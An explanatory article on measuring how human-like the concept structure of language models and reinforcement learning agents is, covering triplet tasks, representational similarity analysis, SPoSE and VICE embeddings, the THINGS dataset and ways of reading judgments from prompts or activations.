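# Measuring how human-like the concepts of language models and reinforcement learning agents are

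## Human concepts, language models and reinforcement learning agents

Representational alignment is the degree to which two information-processing systems, such as two people, or a person and a computer program, represent the world in similar ways. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers all measure it, often under different names. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys their work and tries to give them a common vocabulary. One branch of this research compares people with artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable weights, to find out whether people and trained networks treat the same things as similar.

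*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) illustrates why this matters with the example of a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. Both know their materials very well, but the alchemist would probably learn little from watching the chemist run a reaction, because his assumptions about how the materials work are wrong.

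The comparison is more informative when the networks learn in very different ways. A language model learns from text that people wrote, while a reinforcement learning (RL) agent learns from the rewards for its actions, and its training may include no human language.

### Concept structure and representation

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser et al., 2025) compared people and language models on a large set of questions such as whether *rat* or *meow* is closer in meaning to *cat*. Most people chose *meow*, but the result for every model trained only to predict text was *rat*. Either answer is acceptable, because a rat is the same sort of thing as a cat, a meow is something cats do, and the question doesn't specify which kind of closeness counts.

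The answers to hundreds of such questions show which things a person or a model treats as alike and which as different. This pattern is concept structure. It differs from factual knowledge, since a model could complete the sentence "cats say..." correctly and still place *cat* nearer to *rat*.

Linhardt and colleagues tested the text-only models by feeding in each term and recording the activations, rather than by asking the question in words. Activations are the numbers that a network's units produce in response to an input. Together they form a representation of the term, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. The researchers compared terms using cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the arrows drawn from the origin to the two points. A smaller angle means that the terms are more alike. In these models, *rat* was closer to *cat* than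 *meow* was.

Calling these numbers a representation assumes that they stand for something. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues takes a pragmatic view, counting a system's internal responses as representations insofar as they play that role in its behaviour. It also acknowledges that brain responses to the same thing shift with attention, repetition and context, so an analysis that gives *cat* one fixed point loses some of this variation.

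### How the two kinds of system learn

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of text in a stage called pretraining. At each position, the training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually follows, calculates a penalty of −log *p*, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This doesn't require anyone to label cats as animals. The words *cat* and *rat* appear in similar contexts and call for similar predictions, so training favors similar representations of them.

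An RL agent is a network trained from scratch to choose actions that earn reward in an environment, such as a video game. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new observation. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it observes. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number a little below 1.

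A model-free agent learns its policy or its values directly from experience, without learning to predict what the environment will do next. A model-based agent also learns to predict the consequences of its actions, and uses those predictions to plan. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of video games, used the model-free agent DDQN, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and the model-based agent EfficientZero, which searches through imagined sequences of moves before it acts.

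The contrast between language models and reinforcement learning agents is less clear after pretraining, because developers train most current language models further, using one or more of four methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the prediction task on example answers for the model to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and adjusts the weights directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and its scores serve as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends on a check of the answer, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. Botos and colleagues describe large reasoning models (LRMs) as language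 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and say that developers typically produce them by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in mathematics and code.

Many language models have also been trained with RL, but RLHF and RLVR start from weights already shaped by pretraining on text, whereas an RL agent starts from random weights. The first comparisons, in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), suggest that RLVR changes concept structure less than SFT or DPO does.

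"Language model against RL agent" thus bundles together at least four differences:

- the objective, which is to predict text in one case and to collect reward in the other
- the data, which people wrote in one case and the agent's own actions generate in the other
- the architecture, since most language models are transformers and game-playing agents often are not
- the scale, which can differ enormously: one of the language models that Botos and colleagues tested has 685 billion parameters (adjustable weights)

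A gap in human-likeness between the two could come from any of these, though research on vision models suggests that some matter more than others. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that scale and architecture had essentially no effect on how well vision models matched human responses, while training data and objective had a much larger effect. Across the 77 language models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, those with more parameters tended to match people more closely (a correlation of 0.45), but parameter count explained nothing further once the analysis accounted for the models' other properties. FastText, an older and far smaller method for turning words into vectors, also scored notably high. Size alone therefore seems unlikely to explain such a gap, but findings about image classifiers or text models may not carry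 over to an agent that learned to play a game.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

A claim that a model has human-like concepts may be about the choices it makes, how far apart it represents different items, or how it compares with the brain. These claims require different measurements.

The claim that a model makes the same choices as people is usually tested with a triplet task. In the odd-one-out test, people and models see three items and pick the one least like the other two. In a close variant, used in the *cat* example, they decide which of two items is more like a third. The score is how often the model and people agree. Sucholutsky and Griffiths base their formal definition of alignment on this idea. For *n* objects there are n(n−1)(n−2)/2 questions of the form "is *a* closer to *b* than to *c*?", and the alignment of two systems is the share of those questions they answer the same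 way.

Matching distances is a stricter requirement than matching triplet answers, which show which of two distances is larger but not by how much. Two systems could agree on every triplet and still space their items differently. To test whether the items form the same overall pattern, researchers make a dissimilarity matrix for each system, a table of the distance between every pair of items, and correlate the two tables. This method, called representational similarity analysis (RSA), works even when the raw measurements can't be compared directly. In an early application that Muttenthaler and colleagues describe, Kriegeskorte and co-workers showed the same pictures to monkeys with electrodes in the visual cortex and to people in a brain scanner, then compared the table of distances from the electrode readings with the one from the scans.

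The distances can also come from a model's choices instead of its activations. Studdiford and colleagues collected 35,000 triplet choices from each model and fitted a map to them, placing items closer together the more often the model judged them alike. They then compared it with a map that other researchers had derived from 4.7 million human choices. They chose this method for fairness, since people and models took much the same test and nobody had to decide which of a network's layers holds its concepts.

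The claim about the brain is that a model's activations predict human brain activity. To test it, researchers fit an encoding model, a regression from the network's activations to brain recordings of people who met the same stimuli, and score it on held-out recordings. This score, called neural predictivity, measures only how well the network predicts the brain. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) distinguishes it from reverse predictivity, which measures how accurately brain activity predicts the model's representations, and reports that the two can differ. Because the regression can rely on some of a network's dimensions and ignore others, a network can predict brain activity well even when much of what it represents has no counterpart in the recordings.

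A model that passes one of these tests may fail another. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare the situation to sorting algorithms, where quicksort and bubblesort work differently but return the same list. Systems with different representations can therefore behave identically. It is safer to infer identical behaviour from identical representations, but only in the ideal case where both systems also turn those representations into answers in the same way.

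Real models fall well short of that ideal. Linhardt and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model that had been instruction-tuned (trained further to follow prompts). Judged by its activations, the model agreed with the human majority on 80% of triplets, close to the individual human average of 82%. When the researchers asked it the same questions in words, agreement fell to 44%, which is no better than guessing between two options. Only 4% of the answers were unusable, so formatting does not explain the drop. The 80% is somewhat inflated because it comes from whichever layer scored best, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. In the 7-billion-parameter version, both figures were 79%. Whether the small model looked human-like therefore depended on the readout, the procedure used to take a judgment or a representation from a model.

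Measures of human-likeness also disagree in other studies. In the game study by Botos and colleagues, the language model that played most like people was not the one that best predicted their brain activity. For vision models, *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) reports that the results of its own tests were similar to those of two of four existing similarity tasks, and strongly opposed to those of a pixel-level measure.

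### What one might expect

One reason to expect language models to have human-like concepts is that they learn from text people wrote, which contains the distinctions people make. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises a strong version of this idea: learning a natural language is the same thing as acquiring the ontology (the stock of kinds of things) that the language contains. Its author accepts this view only in part.

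A reward, by contrast, need not favour distinctions that don't affect how an agent should act. The same essay gives the example of chess. A player who thinks of a piece of wood as a pawn can ignore its grain and weight, because they don't matter in the game, and nobody would invent the concept of a pawn without the game. Something similar should hold for an agent that learns only from reward. If the best action is always the same for two objects, the agent loses no reward by representing them identically, however different they look to a person.

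The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take this contrast further in an essay on the safety of language agents, which are programs that plan with a language model and store their goals and beliefs as written sentences. They call the range of agents that reinforcement learning might produce "intrinsically unknowable". As one example, they cite an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent tended to choose the gem. Colour and shape had always coincided in training, so the agent got the same reward whichever one it followed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent could simply be told which one mattered.

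This is good evidence that reward doesn't fully determine which concepts an agent learns. It is weaker evidence that those concepts are unlike human ones, since distinguishing objects by colour is as human as distinguishing them by shape. The argument is also about which goal an agent pursues, and an agent might pursue the wrong object while grouping objects much as people do.

There is also reason to doubt the advantage of text, because people learn concepts by acting as well as by reading and listening. Muttenthaler and colleagues, citing Brooks (1991) and Cisek (1999), note a rival school of thought that emphasises the continuing interaction between an intelligent system and its environment over internal representation. Like a person, and unlike a model pretrained on text, an RL agent takes actions that change what it encounters next. But this school does not predict that such an agent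 will sort objects as people do, and some of its adherents would regard comparing representations as misguided.

The other doubt is that text lacks direct perception, while much human concept learning draws on several senses, as Studdiford and colleagues observe. If the missing senses distorted a model's similarity judgments, models also trained on images should match people better. In their study, image training had no detectable effect by itself, and it was associated with a slightly worse match once the analysis accounted for other differences between the models. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the study included few image-trained models and captioned pictures are a poor substitute for seeing and handling things.

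Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that take know-how or experimentation. Playing an unfamiliar video game is one such task, and both Botos and colleagues and *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) have scored language-based models and RL agents against brain scans of the same human players. These scores test the claim about the brain, but they don't show whether either kind of system would group *cat* with *rat* or with *meow*.

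## Choosing concepts and collecting human judgments

To test whether a model groups concepts as people do, such as whether it puts *cat* with *rat* or with *meow*, researchers first need to record how people group them. They have to decide which items to include, whether to show words or pictures, what task to give people and how many answers to collect. These decisions partly determine the human concept structure that the model is compared with.

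### Which items

Studdiford and colleagues took their items from THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts with photographs of each. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, a study of brain responses to 190 of these concepts, describes them as a systematic sample of concrete American English nouns for things that can be pictured and named. They are basic-level categories, such as *dog*, *car* and *spaghetti*, the level of detail people usually use when naming things. They belong to 27 broader categories, such as vehicles and food. Having both names and photographs makes THINGS convenient for testing both language and vision models, but the database leaves out much of what people think about. The question about *cat* and *meow* could not come from THINGS, because a meow is a sound and can't be photographed.

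Studdiford and colleagues reduced the list to 128 concepts to keep the testing of 77 models manageable. These concepts varied in familiarity, animacy, size and whether they were artificial. They report that the sample and the full set gave nearly the same results for large and small models. They also repeated their analyses with 213 emotion words, which makes it less likely that their conclusions hold only for physical objects.

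Even a carefully chosen list can produce questions that rarely test distinctions within a category. Of the 128 concepts, 31 are foods and 20 are animals. Only 1,140 of the 341,376 possible sets of three concepts, about one in 300, consist entirely of animals, so 35,000 random questions would include only about 117 such sets. A model could confuse lions, hyenas and bears and still score well, as long as it distinguished animals from food and furniture.

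The items also have to be familiar to every system in the comparison. An RL agent that has played only one video game has never encountered a banjo, so testing it would require human judgments about the objects in that game.

### Words or pictures

The people who supplied the THINGS judgments saw photographs, but Studdiford and colleagues gave language models only the names of the objects. Unlike a photograph, a name may not show which meaning the researchers have in mind. For example, the published list of 128 concepts classes *honeypot* as a container but defines it as a South African shrub.

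Photographs also add information that words lack, such as colour and texture, which people may use in their judgments. With only one photograph for each concept, a judgment about dogs is partly a judgment about a particular dog. A disagreement between people and a language model could therefore come from the difference between photographs and words rather than from their concepts. Collecting human judgments of words would remove this difference, but the researchers could not then use the largest existing set of judgments.

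### Which task

In a pairwise rating task, people rate how similar two items are, for instance from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). Averaging the ratings gives a similarity matrix, with no need to fit a statistical model. One drawback is that people use scales differently, so one person may give a 7 where another would give a 5. Large sets of concepts also require many ratings. The 1,854 THINGS concepts form about 1.7 million pairs, and each pair would need ratings from several people.

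A multi-arrangement task collects many distances at once. People arrange pictures on a computer screen, placing similar objects close together, and researchers calculate the dissimilarities from the layout. A single arrangement of 20 pictures gives 190 distances. But the flat screen limits which dissimilarities one arrangement can express. For example, at most three objects can all be the same distance from each other.

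The odd-one-out test avoids both the rating scale and the flat screen. Suppose someone sees a suit, a flamingo and a car, and picks the flamingo. They have judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair, so they find the suit more like the car than like the flamingo, and the car more like the suit than like the flamingo. Their choice doesn't show whether they find the flamingo closer to the suit or to the car.

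Anchored triplets, such as the *cat* question, make one item the reference, and each answer settles only one comparison. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) suggests another reason to prefer the odd-one-out test. People may notice the reference's most prominent feature and compare the other two items on that feature alone. If the reference is a flamingo, for example, they might choose the pinker of the other two items. Without a reference, they have to consider all three pairs, and a single feature is less likely to be relevant to all of them.

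VICE acknowledges that this is speculation. Studdiford and colleagues used anchored triplets for the models, because these were cheaper to run, and odd-one-out judgments for people. They treat the two versions as equivalent and report that both produce comparable structures. This makes a large distortion unlikely, though particular items could still differ even when the overall structures are similar.

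### How SPoSE turns choices into dimensions

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released the 4.7 million judgments behind the human map that Studdiford and colleagues used, along with brain recordings, in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. According to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, the judgments came from 12,340 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, while the MRI data came from only three volunteers. Pooling the judgments assumes that these people share roughly the same concepts. The VICE paper notes that a chef might sort foods differently from other people, and that the results may reflect biases common among American users of the website.

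The 1,854 concepts form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the 4.7 million judgments cover less than half of one percent of them. Each pair of objects appears in about eight judgments on average, usually with a different third object each time. Counting how often people put two objects together would therefore give a very noisy measure of similarity.

Sparse Positive object Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), a method that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines the evidence from all the judgments. It gives each object a list of numbers, one for each dimension, and adjusts them to predict people's choices. The similarity *s* of two objects is the dot product of their lists, which means multiplying their two numbers on each dimension and adding up the results. For objects *x*, *y* and *z*, the predicted probability that someone will treat *y* and *z* as the most similar pair is:

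P(*y*, *z*) = exp(*s*(*y*, *z*)) / [exp(*s*(*x*, *y*)) + exp(*s*(*x*, *z*)) + exp(*s*(*y*, *z*))]

If the three similarities were 2, 1 and 0, for example, the model would give the corresponding pairs probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

The fitting program searches for non-negative numbers that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It also adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the numbers, which pushes most of them towards zero. Without these constraints the dimensions would be arbitrary, because rotating the whole map leaves every dot product unchanged. The constraints also leave each object with sizeable values on only a few dimensions, so two objects count as similar only if they share some of these.

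This makes the dimensions easier to interpret. SPoSE produced 49 dimensions for the THINGS objects, and people could label them coherently. Some were categories, such as animals or food, while others concerned function, material or visual pattern.

The number of dimensions depends partly on the algorithm, so people don't necessarily use exactly 49. VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) uses the same formula for choices as SPoSE but also estimates how uncertain each number is. It then discards any dimension on which five or fewer objects have a value confidently above zero. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran both methods 20 times on about 1.5 million THINGS judgments. VICE kept 44 dimensions on average and SPoSE kept 52, yet representative models from the two methods predicted new choices almost equally well (63.8% and 63.7%).

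The difference between the methods is larger when data are scarce. With 5% of the training judgments, SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE did much better. VICE is therefore probably the better choice for researchers who need to collect judgments on a new set of items.

### The Levels dataset

Random triplets seldom test fine distinctions. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, addressed this with a dataset called Levels, which contains three kinds of odd-one-out question:

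- coarse-grained triplets, with photographs from three different categories
- fine-grained triplets, with three photographs from the same category
- class-boundary triplets, with two photographs from one category and one from another

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images in which dogs and birds are overrepresented. To correct for this, the researchers grouped its classes into 717 broader ones and sampled from those. They recruited 508 people online and kept the data from 473, excluding those who failed attention checks or missed too many questions. Each person answered 330 questions in a session of about 45 minutes, and five people answered each question. The researchers also recorded response times as a rough measure of uncertainty.

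Levels is much better suited to vision models than to text-only models, which would have to compare the names of the pictured objects instead of the photographs. In a fine-grained triplet, all three names would be the same, so a text-only model would have no basis for choosing. In a class-boundary triplet, two names would match, which would give away the answer. Only the coarse-grained questions would still make sense.

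### How many judgments

The number of judgments needed depends on the number of items, *n*, and the number of dimensions, *d*. Studdiford and colleagues found that 30 dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in the human map, and put the minimum for 128 concepts at 26,900 judgments. This matches *n*·*d*·log₂(*n*), which is 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880. However, the formula in their main text squares the logarithm, which would give 188,160, more than five times the 35,000 judgments they collected from each model.

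The square is probably a misprint. Their appendix gives the rule without it and cites work by Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016) on predicting new comparisons from a fitted map. According to the appendix, the prediction error is roughly proportional to √(*d*·*n*·log *n* / *N*), where *N* is the number of judgments, so *N* must grow in proportion to *d*·*n*·log *n* to keep the error constant.

This formula shows how the requirement grows, but not the exact minimum, because it leaves out a constant factor. The result also depends on the base of the logarithm, and a natural logarithm would give about 18,600. Studdiford and colleagues held back 20% of their judgments to check the fit, which left 28,000 for fitting, just above their own minimum.

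The VICE authors derive a more cautious requirement:

*N* ≥ [*n*·*d*·ln(*k* + 1) + ln(1/δ)] / 2ε²

Here each entry in the map can take *k* + 1 values after rounding, ε is the acceptable gap between the error on the fitted judgments and the error on new ones, and δ is the acceptable risk of a larger gap. The table uses their suggested settings of *k* = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001.

| Rule | 128 concepts, 30 dimensions | 1,854 concepts, 49 dimensions |
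|---|---|---|
| *n*·*d*·log₂(*n*) | 26,880 | about 986,000 |
| *n*·*d*·(log₂ *n*)² | 188,160 | about 10.7 million |
| VICE requirement | about 309,000 | about 7.3 million |

The full THINGS set is a rough check on these figures. SPoSE and VICE both came within four percentage points of the estimated best possible accuracy with about 1.5 million judgments, more than the first rule requires but far fewer than the other two do. The first rule therefore seems reasonable for planning, while the VICE requirement is safe but probably excessive. If each person gives 330 judgments, as in Levels, the first rule would take 82 people and the VICE requirement about 940.

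Triplets save less effort over pair ratings when the list of concepts is short. The 128 concepts form only 8,128 pairs, so rating each pair five times would take 40,640 answers, not far above the number of judgments Studdiford and colleagues collected per model.

Reusing the THINGS judgments avoids having to collect new ones, but it introduces another difference between people and models. If the 4.7 million judgments were a random sample of triplets, only about 1,500 would compare only concepts from the set of 128. The human map of those concepts therefore depends mostly on comparisons that include other objects, whereas the models compared the 128 only with one another.

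### Estimating the noise ceiling

People often disagree about the odd one out in a triplet, so no model can match every answer. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this disagreement. Estimating it requires several people to answer the same question. The large THINGS training set used in VICE has only one answer per triplet, so VICE estimates the ceiling from a separate set of 1,000 triplets with 25 answers each.

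A perfect predictor would always give the most popular answer, so it would be right 60% of the time on a triplet where 15 of the 25 people chose the flamingo. From the repeated answers, Muttenthaler and colleagues estimated a ceiling on accuracy of 67.3% for THINGS and 60.7% for a set of adjectives, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A model that agrees with people on 62% of THINGS triplets is therefore only 5.3 percentage points below the estimated ceiling.

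Averaging the share of people who gave the most popular answer can overestimate the ceiling, especially when few people answer each question. If five people guess at random among three options, the most popular answer gets 56% of their votes on average, though nobody could predict a sixth person's guess more than a third of the time.

The Levels study used a leave-one-out method, which avoids this problem. For each question, the researchers checked whether each person's answer matched the majority of the other four, then averaged the results. Agreement was 61.9% for coarse-grained triplets, 65.9% for fine-grained ones and 89.2% for class-boundary ones.

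Models can score above these ceilings. After Muttenthaler and colleagues trained several vision models to imitate human judgments, the models scored between 65.7% and 68.6% on the coarse-grained triplets, above the ceiling. They could do so because the researchers compared them with the majority answer, which varies less than any one person's answer. If a model's score is its agreement with majority answers, the ceiling should measure how well one group's majority answers predict another's.

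Repeated answers also add to the amount of data to collect. A test set like the one for THINGS takes 25,000 answers, nearly as many as the 26,880 needed to map all 128 concepts.

### Other kinds of human data

Similarity judgments are one source of evidence about how people organise concepts, but there are others. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (Hussain, Mata and colleagues, 2024) compares 26 sets of word representations, of which ten came from text, ten from human behaviour and six from brain or eye-tracking recordings. The behavioural sets included a map based on THINGS judgments, ratings of how strongly words involve the senses, and free associations, in which people give the words that a cue brings to mind.

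The researchers used RSA to compare every two sets on the words they shared. The table shows the average correlations.

| | Text | Behaviour | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Behaviour | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Brain | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The sets clustered mainly by the kind of data they came from, and only weakly by the algorithm behind them. The correlation of 0.03 between brain and behaviour is close to zero. This is surely due in part to noise, because the recordings came from people reading or hearing whole sentences, and researchers had to use crude methods to extract a response to each word. Hussain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about other forms of brain data.

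However, noise may not be the whole explanation. A standard correction for noise divides the correlation between two kinds of data by the square root of the product of their internal correlations. This raises the brain-behaviour figure to about 0.18 and the text-behaviour figure to about 0.67, but both should be close to 1 if noise were the only difference. The calculation is rough because it uses averages across datasets with different vocabularies.

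Agreement between two behavioural datasets averaged 0.22, barely more than their agreement with text. This matters when choosing a human reference, because a model that matches one set of human data may match another poorly.

The best behavioural representations predicted ratings of emotional intensity better than the best text representations did, but the text representations were better at predicting how familiar a word is and when people learn it. The strongest set of behavioural representations overall came from free associations. A reference built from free associations would probably place *meow* close to *cat*.

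## Getting a representation out of a model or an agent

Once researchers have chosen their human data, they need data from each model to compare it with. They can prompt a language model for answers or record its hidden activations. An RL agent that has only learned to play a game can't answer questions, so researchers can use only its activations and actions.

### Asking a language model for judgments

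Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, applied RSA to ratings that models give when prompted, a method called Turing RSA. Their human data came from eight people who had rated how related 67 words were in meaning, covering all 2,211 pairs. The researchers gave each model nearly the same instructions as the people and asked for a number from 0 to 100 for each pair. They repeated this with 24 simulated participants, each with a name such as "Ms. Olson". They then averaged the ratings and correlated them with the human average.

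The correlation was 0.74 for GPT-4o, 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for GPT-3.5. GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, reached 0.64 without any prompting. GPT-3.5 probably scored lower than GloVe because it was bad at giving ratings, rather than because it encoded less information about what these words mean.

Removing the participants' names from the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score to 0.52 and GPT-4o's to 0.76, while changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, made little difference. The simulated GPT-4o participants agreed with one another far more than the eight people did. With this method, a model can therefore resemble the average person without reproducing how much people differ.

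The main argument for prompting is that it gives people and models the same test, which Studdiford and colleagues call "species-fair", a term they take from Firestone (2020). Prompting also works for commercial models whose activations are not public.

But models and humans don't always get quite the same test. When Linhardt and colleagues gave models the exact question their human raters had answered, most models scored close to zero because their replies didn't fit the expected format. The models did much better once the prompt also told them to answer with exactly one word.

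A human-likeness score obtained by prompting partly measures how well the model follows instructions. Across the models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, human-likeness correlated at 0.68 with scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. This doesn't prove that instruction-following caused the better match, since human-likeness also correlated with scores on tests of general knowledge. But prompting is a poor way to compare a base model with its tuned version, because tuning teaches the model to follow prompts.

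A model may also interpret the question differently from a person. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used 46 round objects, some of them fruits and vegetables and the rest manufactured. When the prompt didn't specify how to judge similarity, the models mostly matched objects by kind, and one of them, Gemma-2-9B, showed no reliable tendency to match by size. If people interpret the same vague question differently, the mismatch between their answers and the models' may come from the question rather than from the concepts.

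Researchers can avoid invalid answers by checking which of the two permitted answers the model gives a higher probability, instead of waiting for it to write one. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, warn that a model's reply to a question about language may not match its internal representations. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes the related point that the extra work of understanding a question can hide what a small model has learned. Comparing the probabilities of two answers doesn't remove that work, because the model still has to process the question.

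### Recording activations

Recording activations avoids the question, but researchers then have to choose a layer, a token position, a way of combining tokens and a surrounding context.

A transformer processes text in a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a second layer, called an MLP, transforms each token's activations separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers can record the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream in each block, so a model with 24 blocks gives them 72 representations of the same word to choose from.

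Many words also span several tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses the activations at a word's last token, citing earlier evidence that the meaning of the whole word is found there. This choice makes sense in a generative model because the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can draw on the whole word.

For longer texts, researchers either use the last token's representation or average the representations of all tokens (mean pooling). The better choice depends on the model and the layer. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) compared model-based similarity scores with human judgments of speech transcripts and found that the last token was generally worse than mean pooling, except in models built specifically to produce embeddings (vectors meant for comparing texts). That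 result concerns whole sentences and may not apply to single words.

Context can settle which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) supplied that context by giving the model a description and having it predict the word. Each prompt contained some worked examples, each with a description, an arrow and the right word, followed by a new description and an arrow. They recorded the activations in the next-to-last layer at the final arrow.

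In LLaMA3-70B, the arrangement of concepts after one example in the prompt had a correlation of 0.80 with the arrangement after 120 examples. After 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97. With enough examples, the activations predicted 52.4% of individual human choices on THINGS triplets, compared with 43.5% for FastText and an estimated ceiling of 67.7%. Because the arrangement is less stable with few examples, a study needs to report the context as well as the layer.

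Cosine similarity depends on where the origin is. The activations in a layer may all lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, which makes every pair of words look similar. Linhardt and colleagues therefore subtracted each layer's average activation before comparing words, which usually improved agreement with people slightly.

### Layer-by-layer results in 32 language models

Linhardt and colleagues compared readouts on 2,539 triplets, each judged by at least 17 people. They used each word's last token and scored the attention layer, MLP and residual stream in every block.

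The best depth differed between models. Agreement with the human majority generally increased until the later layers. In OpenELM-1.1B it rose almost steadily until the last third of the network, while in Gemma2-2B it had two separate peaks. Agreement changed most smoothly in the residual stream and most erratically in the attention layers, although an attention layer sometimes had the highest agreement. A fixed rule, such as always using the middle block, would therefore favour some model families over others.

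The table compares each model's best layer with its prompted answers. All of the models shown are instruction-tuned.

| Model | Activations, best layer | Prompted answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM-450M | 81% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 69% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 82% | 0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 79% | 70% | 1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 82% | 83% | 3% |

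Model size had little effect on the activations but a large effect on the prompted answers. Someone who only prompted the Llama models would conclude that human-like concepts emerge between 1 and 8 billion parameters, although they can already be found in the smallest model's activations.

Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the score from activations may be an approximate upper limit on the prompted score, but their own results for reasoning models are an exception. They tested two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the best layer agreed with people on 71% of triplets, while its prompted answers agreed on 80%. The researchers speculate that the ability to reason at length makes it less necessary for a model to keep similarities in a form that is easy to read from one layer. They also note that the underlying model had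 been trained mainly on mathematics, which could explain the low score from activations.

### Whether different tasks give the same structure

If a model has a stable set of concepts, different tasks should reveal roughly the same structure. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. For the human data, Dutch-speaking Belgians listed features of each item, and Americans either judged triplets or rated pairs.

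The researchers turned each dataset into a map and measured how much of the variation in one map another explained. For people, the figure was 96% between features and triplets, 84% between features and ratings, and 72% between triplets and ratings. GPT-3, a leading model at the time, was less consistent. Its feature and triplet maps shared 72% of their variation, and its ratings map explained less than half of the variation in either of the others.

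The human consistency is impressive given the differences in language and country, but the choice of items made it easier to achieve. Any task that separates hammers from lizards will produce broadly similar maps, and the human triplets and ratings showed little structure within each group of items. Most of GPT-3's inconsistency came from the rating task. Its ratings explained only 14% of the variation in the human triplet map, while its triplets explained 80%.

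Later models give much better ratings, as Ogg and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues found that a model's activations can keep nearly the same structure when the examples in the prompt change. Neither study repeated the original test, since each obtained its similarities from only one task. The 2023 result is not a finding about current models, but these studies don't show that the inconsistency has gone away.

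Newer evidence suggests that the task still matters. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) collected more than 17.5 million responses from eight instruction-tuned models on two tasks, choosing related words from a list and producing their own associations. The similarities derived from the choices matched the models' hidden activations substantially better than those derived from free associations. Two researchers who gave the same model different tasks could therefore disagree about how well its behaviour reflects its representations.

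### What can be read from an RL agent

An agent such as DDQN typically receives an image of the game and outputs one number for each action, so researchers can't ask it a question about *cat* and *meow*. They can offer it two objects and see which it goes to, as Langosco and colleagues did with the red line and the yellow gem, but this shows what the agent pursues rather than what it treats as alike.

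Researchers can take an agent's activations from several places in its network. Agents that learn from images usually begin with convolutional layers, whose units each respond to a small patch of the screen. If researchers keep every unit separate, an object such as a key produces very different representations in two corners of the screen. Averaging over positions gives the key the same representation everywhere but loses its location.

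Some agents also have a recurrent state, a set of activations carried from one time step to the next. It can hold information that is no longer on the screen, such as whether the player has picked up a key. To record it properly, researchers have to run the agent through the whole sequence of events, because a single image would leave the state almost empty.

The outputs are easier to interpret but contain much less information. Finding a treasure and escaping a monster could have the same value output, and any two situations that call for the same move could have the same policy output. DDQN has no separate policy output, because it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

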